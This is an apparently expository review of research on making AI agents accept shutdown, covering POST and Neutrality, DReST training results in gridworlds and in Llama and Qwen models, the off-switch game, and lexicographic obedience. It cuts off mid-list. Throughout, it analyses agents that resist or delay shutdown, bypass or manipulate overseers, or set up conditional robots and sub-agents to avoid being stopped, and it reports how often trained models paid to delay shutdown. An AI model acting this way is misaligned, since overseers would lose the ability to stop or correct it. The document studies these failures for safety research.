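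Trainers can penalise each trick they think of, but there is no simple formula for what counts as interfering, and nobody understands these systems well enough to tell a general aversion to interfering from a set of aversions to particular tricks. The aversion could also be strong enough throughout training but too weak when the agent meets a far bigger opportunity than any it has seen, as the penalty on the coffee robot was once the delivery was worth enough.

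Thorstad replies that people need to train this particular aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. This assumes much more than that the agent won't always do what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

That is a better answer to the fear of catastrophe than to the worries of an operator who relies on the stop button. Good behaviour in tests is some evidence that an agent won't interfere with the button, but it can't rule out a form of interference that nobody tested for.

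### No preference between runs of different lengths

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) treats full alignment and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as the first two lines of defence, and proposes a third in case both fail. He would give up completeness and have the agent satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it is shut down, and its length is the time until shutdown.

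Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A coffee robot that satisfied POST would always choose three coffees over two in a one-hour run. It would choose at random between three coffees in a one-hour run and twenty in an eight-hour run.

Lacking a preference between those two runs is different from the indifference that Armstrong's compensation produces. If one coffee were added to the shorter run, an indifferent robot would choose that run every time. A robot that lacks a preference would still choose at random, even though it would always take four coffees in an hour over three.

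People have missing preferences too. Thornley imagines someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes the chips when choosing between the two mints. Scores can't represent these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both mints while one mint scored higher than the other. A person's missing preference has limits, and Thornley would choose pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. The POST robot's missing preference has no such limit, so it would still choose at random if the eight-hour run produced 2,000 coffees. All 36 pairs in the fact-finder example can then go without a preference, and the Second Theorem no longer applies.

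Decision theorists have long worried that such an agent could lose out through a series of trades. Someone holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An agent that saw this coming might protect itself by filling in its missing preferences. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers call this irrational because the choice then depends on the past. Thornley needs only that trainers can produce an agent that does it.

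### Why such an agent would not pay to stay on

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs wouldn't resist a stop half the time, because outside training an agent never chooses between runs of known length. Whatever the coffee robot does, somebody might switch it off in a minute or in a week, and a competent agent gives every length some probability. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet against that length at any odds. Resisting a stop and allowing it therefore lead to the same possible lengths, with different probabilities.

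Thornley next argues that an agent with no preference between short and long runs would never give anything up to make one more likely than the other, a property he calls Neutrality. The agent is like a customer at an ice cream shop that is giving away a cone and spinning a wheel to choose the flavour. If the assistant offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, a customer with no preference among the flavours will keep the dollar, and Thornley expects any competent agent to do likewise.

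In his example, the agent cares only about paperclips, so its goals are badly wrong. By resisting, it gives up one paperclip and makes a later stop much more likely.

| | Allow the stop | Resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if stopped early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if stopped later | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent decides by the bottom row and resists the stop. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing the stop gets it more paperclips whether the stop comes early or late, so the neutral agent always allows it.

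Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better in short runs and another in long ones. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Thornley adds further conditions and derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the option X with the highest value of

Σ *u*ₗ(X), summed over every possible length *l*

where *u*ₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length *l*. The probability of each length doesn't appear. With equal weights, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

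Such an agent behaves as if it couldn't change its chances of being stopped, though it may know that it can. Armstrong's agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it may put everything into a project it will almost certainly have to abandon. Trainers can guard against this in a neutral agent by giving short runs more weight. But the weights are set in training and, as the formula stands, wouldn't change if the agent were told that someone will almost certainly switch it off at five o'clock.

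### Where a neutral agent might still resist

The argument holds only if resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have put toward its goals. This is usually true, but Thornley describes exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of its only stop button because the site is convenient. He recommends having several ways to switch the agent off, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

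An agent might also treat running for a long time after resisting shutdown as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips in that case. Neutrality then no longer rules out resistance. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power.

A harder case resembles the 2015 agent with a coin and an arm on its stop button. A money-making agent will soon learn from a coin toss whether it can earn a further $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist a stop only if the news is good. The robot lowers the chance of an early stop from 40% to 10%. A larger share of the longer runs then follow good news, so average earnings in the longer runs rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while earnings in the shorter runs stay at $2. If the robot costs nothing, the neutral agent builds it.

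Thornley replies that an agent needs resources to bind itself in advance, and that an agent that can't do so will allow the stop whatever it learns. But a small cost isn't enough to deter an agent from binding itself. With equal weights, the agent in his example would pay up to about 40 cents in every run to have the robot. A software agent could probably write a conditional script for less.

Neutrality doesn't guarantee obedient sub-agents either. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a 2026 post on training such agents, one participant accepts that a neutral agent would create sub-agents if that helped in runs of every length, but argues that exact copies would be neutral too. The participant adds that people would probably notice, because the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions to avoid an early stop.

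A neutral robot also needs to avoid being hit by cars. Thornley handles this by defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot destroyed by a car has received no signal, so the accident doesn't count as shortening its run, and the robot will wait for a gap in traffic. The same definition would seem to apply when an operator unplugs the robot without sending the signal, so the robot could have as much reason to avoid the operator as the car.

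### The DReST reward

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always takes the best-rewarded action, and so has a preference about how long it runs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, to train agents that choose at random between lengths. The agent goes through the same small environment many times and gets less reward whenever it repeats a length it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random each time.

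The environments are gridworlds, small grids of squares where the agent moves about collecting coins. Each run ends after a set number of steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the present length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most coins it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* gives a perfect short run the same reward as a perfect long one, even if the long run offers more coins.

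With two possible run lengths and λ = 0.9, a perfect first run earns 1. In the second run, repeating the first length earns 0.95 and switching earns 1.05. An agent that chose the long run 32 times in a row would earn only about 0.2 for the last run.

Two measures track what the agent learns. Neutrality, used here as the name of a score, is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, a standard measure of randomness:

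Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47 and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, judged against the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (expected coins in runs of length *l*) / (most coins possible in runs of length *l*)

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy maximising the DReST reward over more than one run has the highest possible score on both measures. They also trained simple agents that scored well on both, but only in a single gridworld.

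### Results in gridworlds and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. For comparison, they trained "default" agents whose reward was only the value of the coins.

| Agent, on new gridworlds | Usefulness | Neutrality |
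|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chooses one length 79% of the time scores a Neutrality of about 0.75, so the choice was random but far from even. The default agents did better on the gridworlds used in training, but the DReST agents were more useful on the new ones. The second result surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from learning the training gridworlds too closely.

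They then turned the task into multiple-choice questions for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. On 1,000 new questions, the default version always pressed the delay button and took the larger coin. The DReST version took the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option.

These results don't show that the model would refuse to give something up for a longer run, which is what matters for shutdown. In another test of 100 questions, the model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The default version did so 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%. That is a large fall, but 47% is roughly the rate that random choice would produce.

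*Towards shutdownable agents*, a revised account of the same project, addresses this problem. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 questions covering many kinds of task. They then asked 500 questions in which a model could delay shutdown by accepting a lower score at every run length. An ordinary maximiser would delay, because delaying always raised the expected score, but a neutral agent would never accept the lower scores.

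| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

After training, both models had a probability well below one half of paying to delay shutdown, so the training did more than make their answers random. The training had never included a question of this kind, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. Still, a neutral agent should never pay, and Qwen would pay about three times in ten if it sampled its answers from these probabilities. An operator could avoid nearly all of these cases by always taking the model's most likely answer, but that would also remove the random choice between run lengths.

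The models differed on control questions where delaying shutdown improved the score at every length. Qwen favoured delaying, as it should, but Llama became less likely to delay. Llama seems to have learned something closer to leaving the shutdown time alone, which is safe but not what the training was for.

Thornley favors POST over a trained aversion because trainers can easily see how long a run lasted, and so reward the right thing, and because a simple rule should carry over well to new situations. Llama's mistake, though, suggests that a model can learn even a simple rule slightly wrong. Nobody involved has yet compared the two approaches directly. Cullen and colleagues list that comparison as future work, along with tests on agents that operate real software.

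### The cost in performance

Thorstad thinks this kind of safety requires giving up too much. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely.

In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent chooses at random between the two lengths, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad adds that this loss can grow without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

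Thorstad calls the device a "shutdown button", but in the original gridworld experiments it delays shutdown. In the gridworld that Cullen and colleagues illustrate, it adds one step, not three. The agent still has the same problem after these corrections. The table uses Cullen and colleagues' coin values of 2 and 4, and assumes that the short run has time only for the smaller coin.

| Gridworld | Ordinary agent | DReST agent, even split | Loss |
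|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues (2 or 3 steps) | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Thorstad (2 or 5 steps) | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Long run worth 100 | 100 | 51 | 49% |

The number of coins lost has no limit, as Thorstad says, but if an agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths, the share lost never exceeds half. All three DReST agents would have a perfect Usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful". They don't use that measure because an agent could do well on it only by always choosing the longer run, and an agent that prefers longer runs may resist shutdown.

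Thornley answers in the POST-agency paper that the agent chooses at random only in training. In use, every option leaves some chance of each possible run length, and an agent that follows Neutrality+ has complete preferences among such options. It can invest, plan and work as hard as any other agent. He also denies that it makes the tax-dodger's mistake. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, but the neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

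That makes the agent consistent, but its user may well care how long it runs. Thornley's own example shows a bigger loss than Thorstad's. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if nobody stops it first. Stealing raises the chance of an early stop from 1% to 99%. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, yet the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is stopped early.

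He offers three replies:

- Any method short of full alignment will produce some choices that people dislike.
- The thief lets people shut it down, so they avoid the worse problem of a thief that doesn't.
- They can then retrain it. If it learns to count stealing as worth nothing instead of $2, working is better at both lengths and it works.

Retraining is the most useful of these, and Thornley expects it to eventually remove all the bad effects of such recklessness. That seems too hopeful, since people can correct only what they notice, and some thefts can't be undone. He is more convincing when he says that designers would need to get only one simple condition right at the first attempt and could improve the rest later.

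How much the lost performance matters also depends on who decides how long the agent runs. In the gridworlds, only the agent can delay shutdown, so if it has no preference about how long it runs, it wastes the opportunity. The coffee robot's owner can get a longer run by leaving the robot switched on.

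## Agents that accept shutdown because they are unsure of their goal

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen when somebody tells it to stop. Stuart Russell would like all capable machines to work this way, because he thinks nobody can state an objective completely. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that people in stories who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles:

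- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Reaching for an off switch is one of the things people do, so a machine built on these principles would treat it as evidence.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* turns this idea into a small model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities. It can do one of three things:

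- act at once, which is worth *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell the person what it plans to do and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead (worth *U*) or switches it off (worth 0)

Acting at once stands for any way of avoiding oversight, including disabling the switch. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, so the robot and the person have the same payoffs.

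A person who never makes mistakes allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting always produces the better of *U* and 0. That is at least as good as *U*, and at least as good as 0, whatever *U* turns out to be. The same must hold on average:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, the left side is strictly larger, so waiting is better than deciding alone.

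Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the robot is 60% confident that its action is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the action if it is bad.

The coffee robot had no such reason to wait, because in its model a press had nothing to do with whether the delivery was a good idea. If the person presses at random, the value of waiting lies between E[*U*] and 0, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. In the off-switch game, the press depends on whether the action is bad, so the robot stops because the order is evidence that the action is bad. Thorstad's dog, by contrast, may drop its find simply because its owner said so.

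### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, which is still the best option. Waiting may not be the best option at other levels of confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
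|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

At 95% confidence, the robot bypasses the person, because it expects about two out of three stops to be mistakes. At 10%, it switches itself off without asking. If *p* is the robot's confidence and *e* is the person's error rate, waiting beats acting when

20 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) > 10 × *p* × *e*

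The left side is the harm the person would prevent, and the right side is the good they would block by mistake. The robot stops deferring at about 94.7% confidence if the error rate is 10%, and at about 99.5% if it is 1%.

The robot's confidence is its own estimate and may be wrong. If it is 95% sure that each action is good, but only 60% of them are, it will act at once and lose 2 on average, whereas waiting would have gained it 4.6.

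People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* models this by making a mistake less likely the more it would cost. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that chance rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure how good the action is and the person is much more likely to allow good actions than bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a small first term, since it is sure of its goal and its passenger is a poor judge, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off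 switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and mistakes and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's judgement is imperfect, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The formula for Δ shows that even uncertainty may not be enough.

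Designers can't fix this by making a robot doubt everything. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced what it achieved, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A coffee robot with no information about its owner's tastes will wait for approval, but it has no basis for choosing which drink to suggest.

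### Misleading answers

Even a very small rate of human error can be enough to make an AI stop deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers are always right, asking her first is worth 40.5, only 0.5 more. If a fraction ε of her answers are wrong, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

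Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, Rob will go ahead without asking if sufficiently confident, though the level of confidence required varies. Designers could build an assistant that assumes people never mislead it, but this would make it worse at any work that requires understanding people.

Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it could then decide for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. An assistant can therefore be willing to consult people and still ignore their order to stop.

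One defence is that Rob is right to go ahead. According to a result by Milli and colleagues, summarised in *The Veto Variable*, an agent can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions literally. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning looks fine if its starting beliefs are reasonable. But specifying reasonable starting beliefs about human preferences may be as hard as specifying the preferences themselves, which the off-switch game was meant to avoid. A mistake could also be permanent, as in an example Neth takes from Russell, where a machine's remedy for climate change turns the sky orange.

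Neth's other objection is that an AI agent may choose not to learn. The argument for waiting resembles a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information in case it is misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation for realistic problems, so a real agent should expect to make mistakes. Neth shows that even a small chance of a mistake can sometimes make it rational to refuse information.

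This is a good objection to the claim that such agents always defer, but it gives little indication of how often a real agent would refuse to learn. The misleading answers are the more practical worry, because people give them every day. Neth presents designers with a dilemma. They can prove that an agent will defer if they make strong assumptions, but real agents may not satisfy those assumptions. Weak assumptions cover more agents but prove little. Such proofs are even harder to apply to language models, because nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

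### A wrong model of what people want

Even a perfectly reliable person can't correct a robot that misinterprets what it learns. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error could cause this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goal while trying to serve it.)

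Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. The two cases are equally likely. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Such a robot can still learn about the person's preference, but it always takes the risky action because both values are higher than 1.

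The robot is faulty and the action is harmful in 5% of cases. These cases cost an average of 2.5 per run, more than the 2 that the best outcome is worth. Giving the person a stop order doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. Carey tries several repairs:

- Hard-coding obedience to the stop order works if the robot can't avoid receiving it. The person asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot chooses the other one. This is worth 0.9 on average, because sound robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0.
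- If the robot can take a route on which nobody can give it the order, the faulty robot takes that route and the losses return.
- A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the sound ones, so the average is 0.
- Compensation like Armstrong's works if the detour costs the robot a little. It fails if the detour brings a small gain, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

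Testing the robot's predictions may not reveal the fault either. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model had predicted the person's choices accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and which always performs the bad one. The person always chooses the good action, but the robot records it only as "the action", so it predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will then ignore every stop order.

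Carey made up the error rates, so the examples don't show how common such faults would be. They do show that relying on a robot's uncertainty to make it accept shutdown can fail because of the kind of mistake a stop button is meant to guard against. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the robot's beliefs and goals are badly wrong.

### A robot that has learned all it can

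The robot in the off-switch game defers to the person because the person knows something that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the robot no other source of information. If it had one, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

In the earlier example, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time was worth 4.6 when the robot was 60% confident. Suppose the robot could instead block its switch, read the person's old messages and judge correctly 99% of the time. Doing so would be worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.86, so the robot would block the switch. A robot that expects to learn enough later also has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

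The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raises it as an objection to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure of the colour, so it has something to learn from people. But if every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, it will never learn that people don't want them, and once it knows the colour it has no reason to defer.

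A defender can reply that people should not switch off a robot that has learned what they really want, because doing so would leave them worse off. This is right as long as the robot's list of possible goals includes the true one, but a designer who was sure of that would have much less need for a stop button.

Giving the robot uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't help. Russell accepts that the robot can average over it and treat the average as a fixed objective. The robot defers only if it expects to learn something from people, and it gradually loses that reason as it learns. This loss might take a very long time, in which case people would have many chances to notice a mistake.

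### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

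| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and stops it. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and allows it. The average result is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, which is safe only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best plan has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares, even though a person with version 2.0 who gets legacy code loses 1 and has no chance to stop it.

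Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting for the person's approval is among the best plans if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. Smaller improvements in what the person can see or the assistant can say may make the assistant wait less often. In a variation with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit. When the person can see the full version number, the average result improves from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant waits for only one of the two types of code. In another example, an assistant that always waits almost never does so once it can send one more kind of message. An AI might therefore ask for approval less often after its operator buys a better monitoring screen.

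These results still assume that asking takes no time or effort. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the original game also depend on this assumption. In the example with a perfect judge, waiting at 95% confidence was worth only 1 more than acting, so the agent would bypass even a flawless supervisor if consulting them reduced the payoff by more than 1.

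### An informed person and a harmless stop

A robot could wait for permission every time and still leave the person with no real control, by misleading them or by making itself too important to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask how an agent must behave to rule this out. Their model is a chain of causes:

1. The agent acts, perhaps changing what the person knows or wants.
2. The person asks it to shut down, or doesn't.
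3. The agent decides how to respond.
4. The agent and any other agents it has created shut down or carry on.
5. The person ends up better or worse off.

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that a user never asks to end it (step 1), or open a new window after the user closes the old one (step 3).

They call an agent's policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

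- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *S* = 0 means that the agent has shut down and *H* = 0 is a request to shut down. The "do" means that the agent would shut down if somebody made the request, even in situations where nobody would in fact make it.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse than stopping.
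- Caution: E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0, where *U* is the person's utility and 0 is a neutral level. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than that.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never leaves the person below the neutral level of 0 on average. If carrying on would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The policy is therefore worth at least as much as always shutting down, which caution ensures is worth at least 0.

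Without vigilance, the chatbot could obey every request and still do harm by hiding whatever would make the user want to leave. An agent that lacks caution could take over an electricity network so that switching it off would black out a city. A well-informed person might then leave it running even if it was doing harm. A cautious agent has to avoid making people depend on it in this way, or keep a safe way to hand back control.

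An agent that learns people's preferences can fail these conditions even when it stops at the right times. Suppose the chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, works out what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned, because it shuts down whenever it should. But if a user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave that user worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent avoids this problem for every change of mind that leaves the person vigilant if and only if the agent satisfies obedience and vigilance.

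The definition still allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as people were better off letting it continue than stopping it. The definition also requires constant supervision, and it counts a person who always asks for a shutdown as vigilant.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that does the task as well as possible while meeting the three conditions. Applying it directly requires knowing the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person and rewarding the agent for effects that are small or reversible. The definition is more useful as a guide for testing, because it concerns what the agent does rather than how it reasons.

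### Russell's case at its strongest

Russell's best argument is that a machine that is certain of the wrong objective has no reason to accept correction, and that people will almost always give machines an objective that is partly wrong. This argument doesn't require uncertain machines always to defer. A machine that treats a partly wrong objective as complete is mistaken about what it is supposed to do. If it is instead accurately uncertain, it defers for the same reason that it does its work well, so it would not gain by evading deference as it might if deference were an added rule.

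An agent that is unsure of its goal has an advantage over Armstrong's indifferent agent, which has no reason to keep its button working. The uncertain agent may have reason to repair a broken switch and tell the person what it is about to do, because both make the person's decision more useful to it. A theorem by Carey and Everitt supports this. Suppose an agent shuts down whenever it should, but not indiscriminately, and is cautious and in control of its own shutdown. If it can't rule out that shutdown is needed whenever the person asks for it or fails to be vigilant, then it must keep the person vigilant and obey their requests, because it can't otherwise be sure of stopping when it should.

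Russell's approach shows that not every goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, since the robot's goal in the off-switch game gives it a reason not to. The machine's uncertainty about its goal matters because people keep providing evidence. Averaging over the uncertainty would make it irrelevant only if no further evidence could arrive. The fear that a doubtful robot would be useless is mostly misplaced, because a robot with accurate beliefs stops asking once it has good reason to be confident.

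He has a partial answer to Neth and to Garber and colleagues. The machines they describe bypass people only when the machines expect this to serve people better, and if the machines' beliefs are accurate, bypassing people does serve them better on average. This may not satisfy an operator, who can't easily tell an accurate machine from an overconfident one and sees both ignore the switch.

Russell has no answer to Carey's sign error or the coloured paperclips, because in both cases the possibilities the machine considers don't include the true one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that the proof that such a robot benefits people depends on assumptions about its starting beliefs. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to weigh the preferences of several people and how to keep a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.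 A robot that could persuade its owner to like whatever it was doing might never receive a stop order.

Carey thinks it is feasible to combine an uncertain objective with a verified shutdown module. The module would have to override the robot's other decisions, and the robot would need some small incentive to keep the module in place even when its model of human preferences was wrong. Carey doesn't say how to create that incentive.

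## Putting shutdown above the task, or making it the goal

Carey's shutdown module would have to override everything else the robot decides. A designer could write the same priority into the robot's preferences, so that no amount of delivered coffee would outweigh ignoring a stop order. A stranger proposal is to make being switched off the robot's main goal. Both approaches drop Armstrong's attempt to make shutting down exactly as valuable as doing the work.

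### Why no fixed penalty is large enough

The penalty for blocking the coffee robot's switch stopped working once the delivery was worth enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) finds the same weakness in a fixed bonus for obedience. In the paper's model, a person tells the robot to stop or to carry on, and the robot then chooses whether to shut down and what to do about its task. It gets the bonus if it shuts down when told to stop or stays on when told to carry on.

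Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 15 for obeying a stop order and 10 for each coffee it delivers. With one coffee left, it earns more by obeying, so it obeys. With two left, ignoring the order earns 20, so it disobeys. A bonus of 1,000 works until the robot has more than 100 deliveries left. A finite bonus or penalty guarantees obedience only if the designer can put an upper limit on what the robot's work could be worth in total.

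An infinite bonus would always outweigh the work, but it would also make the robot useless. Infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 20, so an obedient robot would have no reason to deliver two coffees instead of one. An infinite penalty causes a similar problem when the robot is unsure what will happen. A one-in-a-million chance and a 50% chance of an infinite loss both give an infinite expected loss, so the robot would rate a careful plan no better than a reckless one.

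### Ranking obedience first

Benavoli and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping two scores and never adding them together. The first records whether the robot obeyed the person's instruction about shutting down, and the second is the value of its work. The robot compares its options on the first score and uses the second only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ranking, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The robot won't ignore an order even to make a million coffees, but when the person has told it to carry on, it still prefers making two coffees to making one.

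They would build the first score in by hand, because a robot that learned it from examples of people's choices might learn the wrong rule. For instance, if the examples left out what the person had ordered, the robot would learn to always prefer shutting down or never prefer it, depending on which choice was more common. They leave open how to implement the ranking in a working system.

The ranking also doesn't address whether the robot may influence the command. In the model, the person has already given the command when the robot chooses, and the robot gets the same top score for obeying either command. A real coffee robot could still take the back stairs to avoid hearing a command, so ranking obedience first meets Thornley's first clause but not his second.

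### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to close this gap with more scores. From most to least important, they are:

1. **Deference:** 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or for switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** a penalty for any change in the chance that the switch works.
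3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
5. **The task:** a value that can't go above *B* or below −*B*.

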